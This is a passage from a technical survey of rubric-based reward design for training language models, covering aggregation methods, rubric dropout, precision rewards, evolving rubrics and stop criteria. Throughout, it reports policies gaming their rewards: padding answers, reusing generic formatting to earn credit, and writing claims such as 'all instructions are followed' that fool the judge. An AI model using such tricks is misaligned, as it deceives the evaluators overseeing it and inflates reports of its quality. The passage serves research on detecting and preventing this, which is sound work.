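|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
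| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness without losing coverage, but the policy still scored well below the untrained model. According to the paper, the untrained model's cautious answers fail most of the specific requirements. ProRubric also adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still earn reward. The trained policy's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

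Strict grouping may not be necessary. Asking the judge for one rating of the whole list, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their best variant, worked about as well in medicine and requires no rewriting. Giving partial credit within ProRubric's groups also made almost no difference.

Better coverage doesn't require such low appropriateness. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers, with no reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. But the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's barely changed.

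#### Is the rubric or the sum at fault?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap between rubric scores and overall quality to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this because changing only the aggregation, without rewording any criteria, recovers part of the loss. In medicine, grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and the single rating recovered 10.7.

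This shows that aggregation matters, but more than 60% of the loss remained. The remedy's failure clauses also supply missing requirements, since they penalise needless tests and no original criterion did. The two explanations are compatible, because a policy can offset a missing recommendation with padding only if the reward adds up criteria and none of them penalises the padding.

In science, where appropriateness fell by about 11 points, the wording of the criteria also mattered. Grouping the original criteria, rating them as a single list, or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points each. ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 points. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, and the paper suggests that it is hard for a judge to check several such criteria at once unless they have been combined into a clear description.

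The effect also depends on the subject. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 7.1 points in general dialogue but raised it by 16.0 points in writing, and the paper does not establish why.

#### All or nothing

The strictest way to combine criteria is to give a reward of 1 if a response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The average share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The test favours the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward because it scores responses by the same rule. Even so, the model trained with the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

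All-or-nothing rewards work only if the policy sometimes succeeds. In the medical experiment, when all of ProRubric's groups were merged into one, about two-thirds of the sets of sampled responses had the same reward for every response in the set, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. All-or-nothing rewards also make the whole reward depend on the least clear criterion, a weakness they share with vetoes in evaluation.

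### Changing which criteria count

Rubrics for different prompts often share generic criteria such as "well-organized" and "uses clear language". *Rubric Dropout* argues that these are stable targets for exploitation. If a policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, it can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt regardless of the content, and training reinforces the habit at each step.

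To track the effect, the researchers graded the same responses every 20 steps with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics, both judges' scores on a hard subset of HealthBench rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

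The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

$s_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion *k*, $w_k$ is its weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria always count. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, since otherwise their rewards would not be comparable. The method needs no extra judge calls.

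The paper gives a partial explanation of why this might help. Suppose each criterion has a probability *f* of dropping out, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion *k* and the average verdict in its group. Before the algorithm standardises the rewards, dropout multiplies the response's average lead by $1-f$ and gives that lead a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

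The standardisation removes the scaling and leaves only the noise, which is largest when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. If *f* is one-half, a lead from a single criterion vanishes half the time, while a lead spread over three criteria vanishes completely only one time in eight. This could slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy just one criterion, but the paper offers this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

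The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy | Subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
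| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter policy's best medical score was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout, so stopping training at the right moment would have worked almost as well. Dropout also left most of the false credit in place. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. With 60% dropout, the medical score late in training was slightly worse than with none.

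Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting and each is independently dropped half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that share to half. This change further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three sizes.

A method called POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to the most informative criteria, which are those on which the verdicts within a group vary most. It did worse than ordinary training, with a late medical score of 27.0% compared with 28.2%. Verdicts may vary most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit, so giving them extra weight could speed up the exploitation. That explanation is untested, and the comparison covers only one subject and one model size.

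Dropout does not correct a judge's misreading of a criterion. If the judge takes "complete" to mean "covers many topics", dropout makes the reward for long answers less regular but adds no reward for what the rubric's author meant.

### Penalising unnecessary and false content

Most rubric rewards resemble what statisticians call recall, because they measure how much of the desired content a response includes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and true:

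$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i,\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Here *n* is the number of sentences, $N_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* is necessary, $C_i$ is 1 if it is factually correct, and *R* is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The reward, $F_\beta$, is high only if *P* and *R* are both high, and a β above 1 gives more weight to *R*.

Suppose a 20-sentence page about ibuprofen meets every criterion, but only three of its sentences are both necessary and true. Its precision is 0.15, and with β = 1 its reward is 0.26. A two-sentence answer that meets criteria worth two-thirds of the weight, with both sentences necessary and true, gets a reward of 0.80.

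The judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so three sentences that all warn of kidney damage get a third of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the response.

Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with several rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results and also compared each policy's responses with the untrained model's, without using a rubric:

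| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Precision, judge labels each sentence directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Precision, with credit shared between sentences | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

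The two generic criteria required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They hardly helped, although the precision reward measures the same qualities. This may be partly because a judge giving a single verdict on a long response has to decide how much padding is too much, while sentence-by-sentence verdicts are easier to make. But two criteria among many also carry much less weight than precision does in $F_\beta$, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of clarity and weight.

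The gain was smaller in science, where the policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 38.6% to 61.5%. These comparisons used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues that emphasise factual errors, which favours a reward that checks facts.

The precision reward has two main drawbacks. First, the judge must check every sentence as well as every criterion, and the judge that Ryu and colleagues chose agreed only moderately with stronger models on whether a sentence was necessary (a correlation of 0.53). Second, the reward depends more heavily on the rubric being complete. If no criterion covers stomach bleeding, a sentence that warns of it counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward.

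#### Criteria against known tricks

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to forbid a trick once someone has seen it. During early training runs, He and colleagues found their policy adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other required the last sentence to be complete.

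They report that this solved the problem and that the tricks returned without the added criteria, but they give no figures. They had also trained their judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, so the criteria were not the only defence. "Weird artifacts" is vague, but the judge can tell from the example what to look for. Such a list covers only the tricks someone has already noticed.

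### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Rubrics can also grow during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a model compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt at every step. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The model turns differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover into new weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria are added to the original human-written ones.

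The case for this approach includes a mathematical bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and some are missing from the rubric, the error in the direction of each training update satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le C\sum_{i\in\text{missing}}|w_i|$$

where *g* is the average update under each reward and *C* depends on the policy. Adding the missing criteria lowers the limit on the error. The bound assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct and that the judge applies them as intended, so it offers no protection against an ambiguous new criterion.

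The method improved a 7-billion-parameter policy's results on test sets that did not contain the new criteria:

| Measure | Fixed human rubric | Rubric revised in training |
|---|---|---|
| Score on general prompts | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Score on expert prompts | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| GPQA accuracy | 36.2% | 38.1% |

AlpacaEval compares responses to everyday instructions with those of a reference model, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Adding a fixed set of universal requirements to the human rubric was less effective and lowered the score on general prompts to 59.4. Drawing new criteria from a comparison of two responses also gave better results than drawing them from one response at a time.

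The method adds considerable work. Besides the eight comparisons per prompt, the judge has to grade nearly twice as many criteria on general prompts, whose original rubrics average about ten criteria. The method also did little to prevent padding when Ryu and colleagues tried it on medical prompts. The trained model's responses averaged 8,736 characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time.

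*DR Tulu* (2025) applies changing rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and cites what it finds. According to Ryu and colleagues, its rubrics draw on search results and add criteria for both useful new content and undesirable behaviour seen in the policy's responses.

Attacking the rubric before training can expose weaknesses before the policy exploits them, whereas revising it during training can only address behaviour that has already appeared. A team could do both, but it should still keep one fixed rubric for monitoring, because scores under a changing rubric are not comparable across training steps.

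### What to monitor and when to stop

Since the training judge's reward can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, the team needs other signals to decide when to stop:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges, same rubric | False credit from the training judge | Omissions, and readings that the judges share |
| Criteria kept out of training | Damage to qualities the training rubric neglects | Anything those criteria also omit |
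| Comparison with the untrained model, without a rubric | Padding, false claims and lower overall quality | Which criterion caused the problem |
| Length, unfinished responses and repeated templates | Padding and formulaic answers | Shortcuts that fit in a short response |
| Qualified people reading a sample | Wrong readings that all the judges share | Rare failures |

The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. They tracked its score, the gap between the two judges, the share of credits it rejected, and the training reward on the full rubric. A reference panel can also supply the exploitation rate, and the self-internalization gap can be a further warning.

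Simple statistics on the responses, such as length, take even less compute. Late in ordinary science training in *Rubric Dropout*, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger judge with the same rubric would not have been enough, because coverage rose even under a judge not used in training. The damage appeared only on criteria kept out of training and in comparisons without a rubric. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8, so a first check at step 100 would have come after most of the decline.

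Before training, the team should decide which scores to protect and how far each may fall. During training, it can save a copy of the policy at each check. It can stop training when the stronger judge's score or the score on held-out criteria has declined over several checks in a row, since a single drop may be noise. It can then return to the best saved copy that meets all the limits. That copy needs a final test on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high.

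If appropriateness falls from the first check onwards, early stopping only yields a model close to the untrained one, so the reward itself needs to change. The team can start with the criteria on which the stronger judge most often rejects the credit given, and people should read some of the rejected responses to find out whether to fix the wording or the judge. If the judges agree on the credit but people still prefer the untrained model's answers, the team should look for a missing criterion or an aggregation method that lets credit on easy criteria make up for failures on essential ones.
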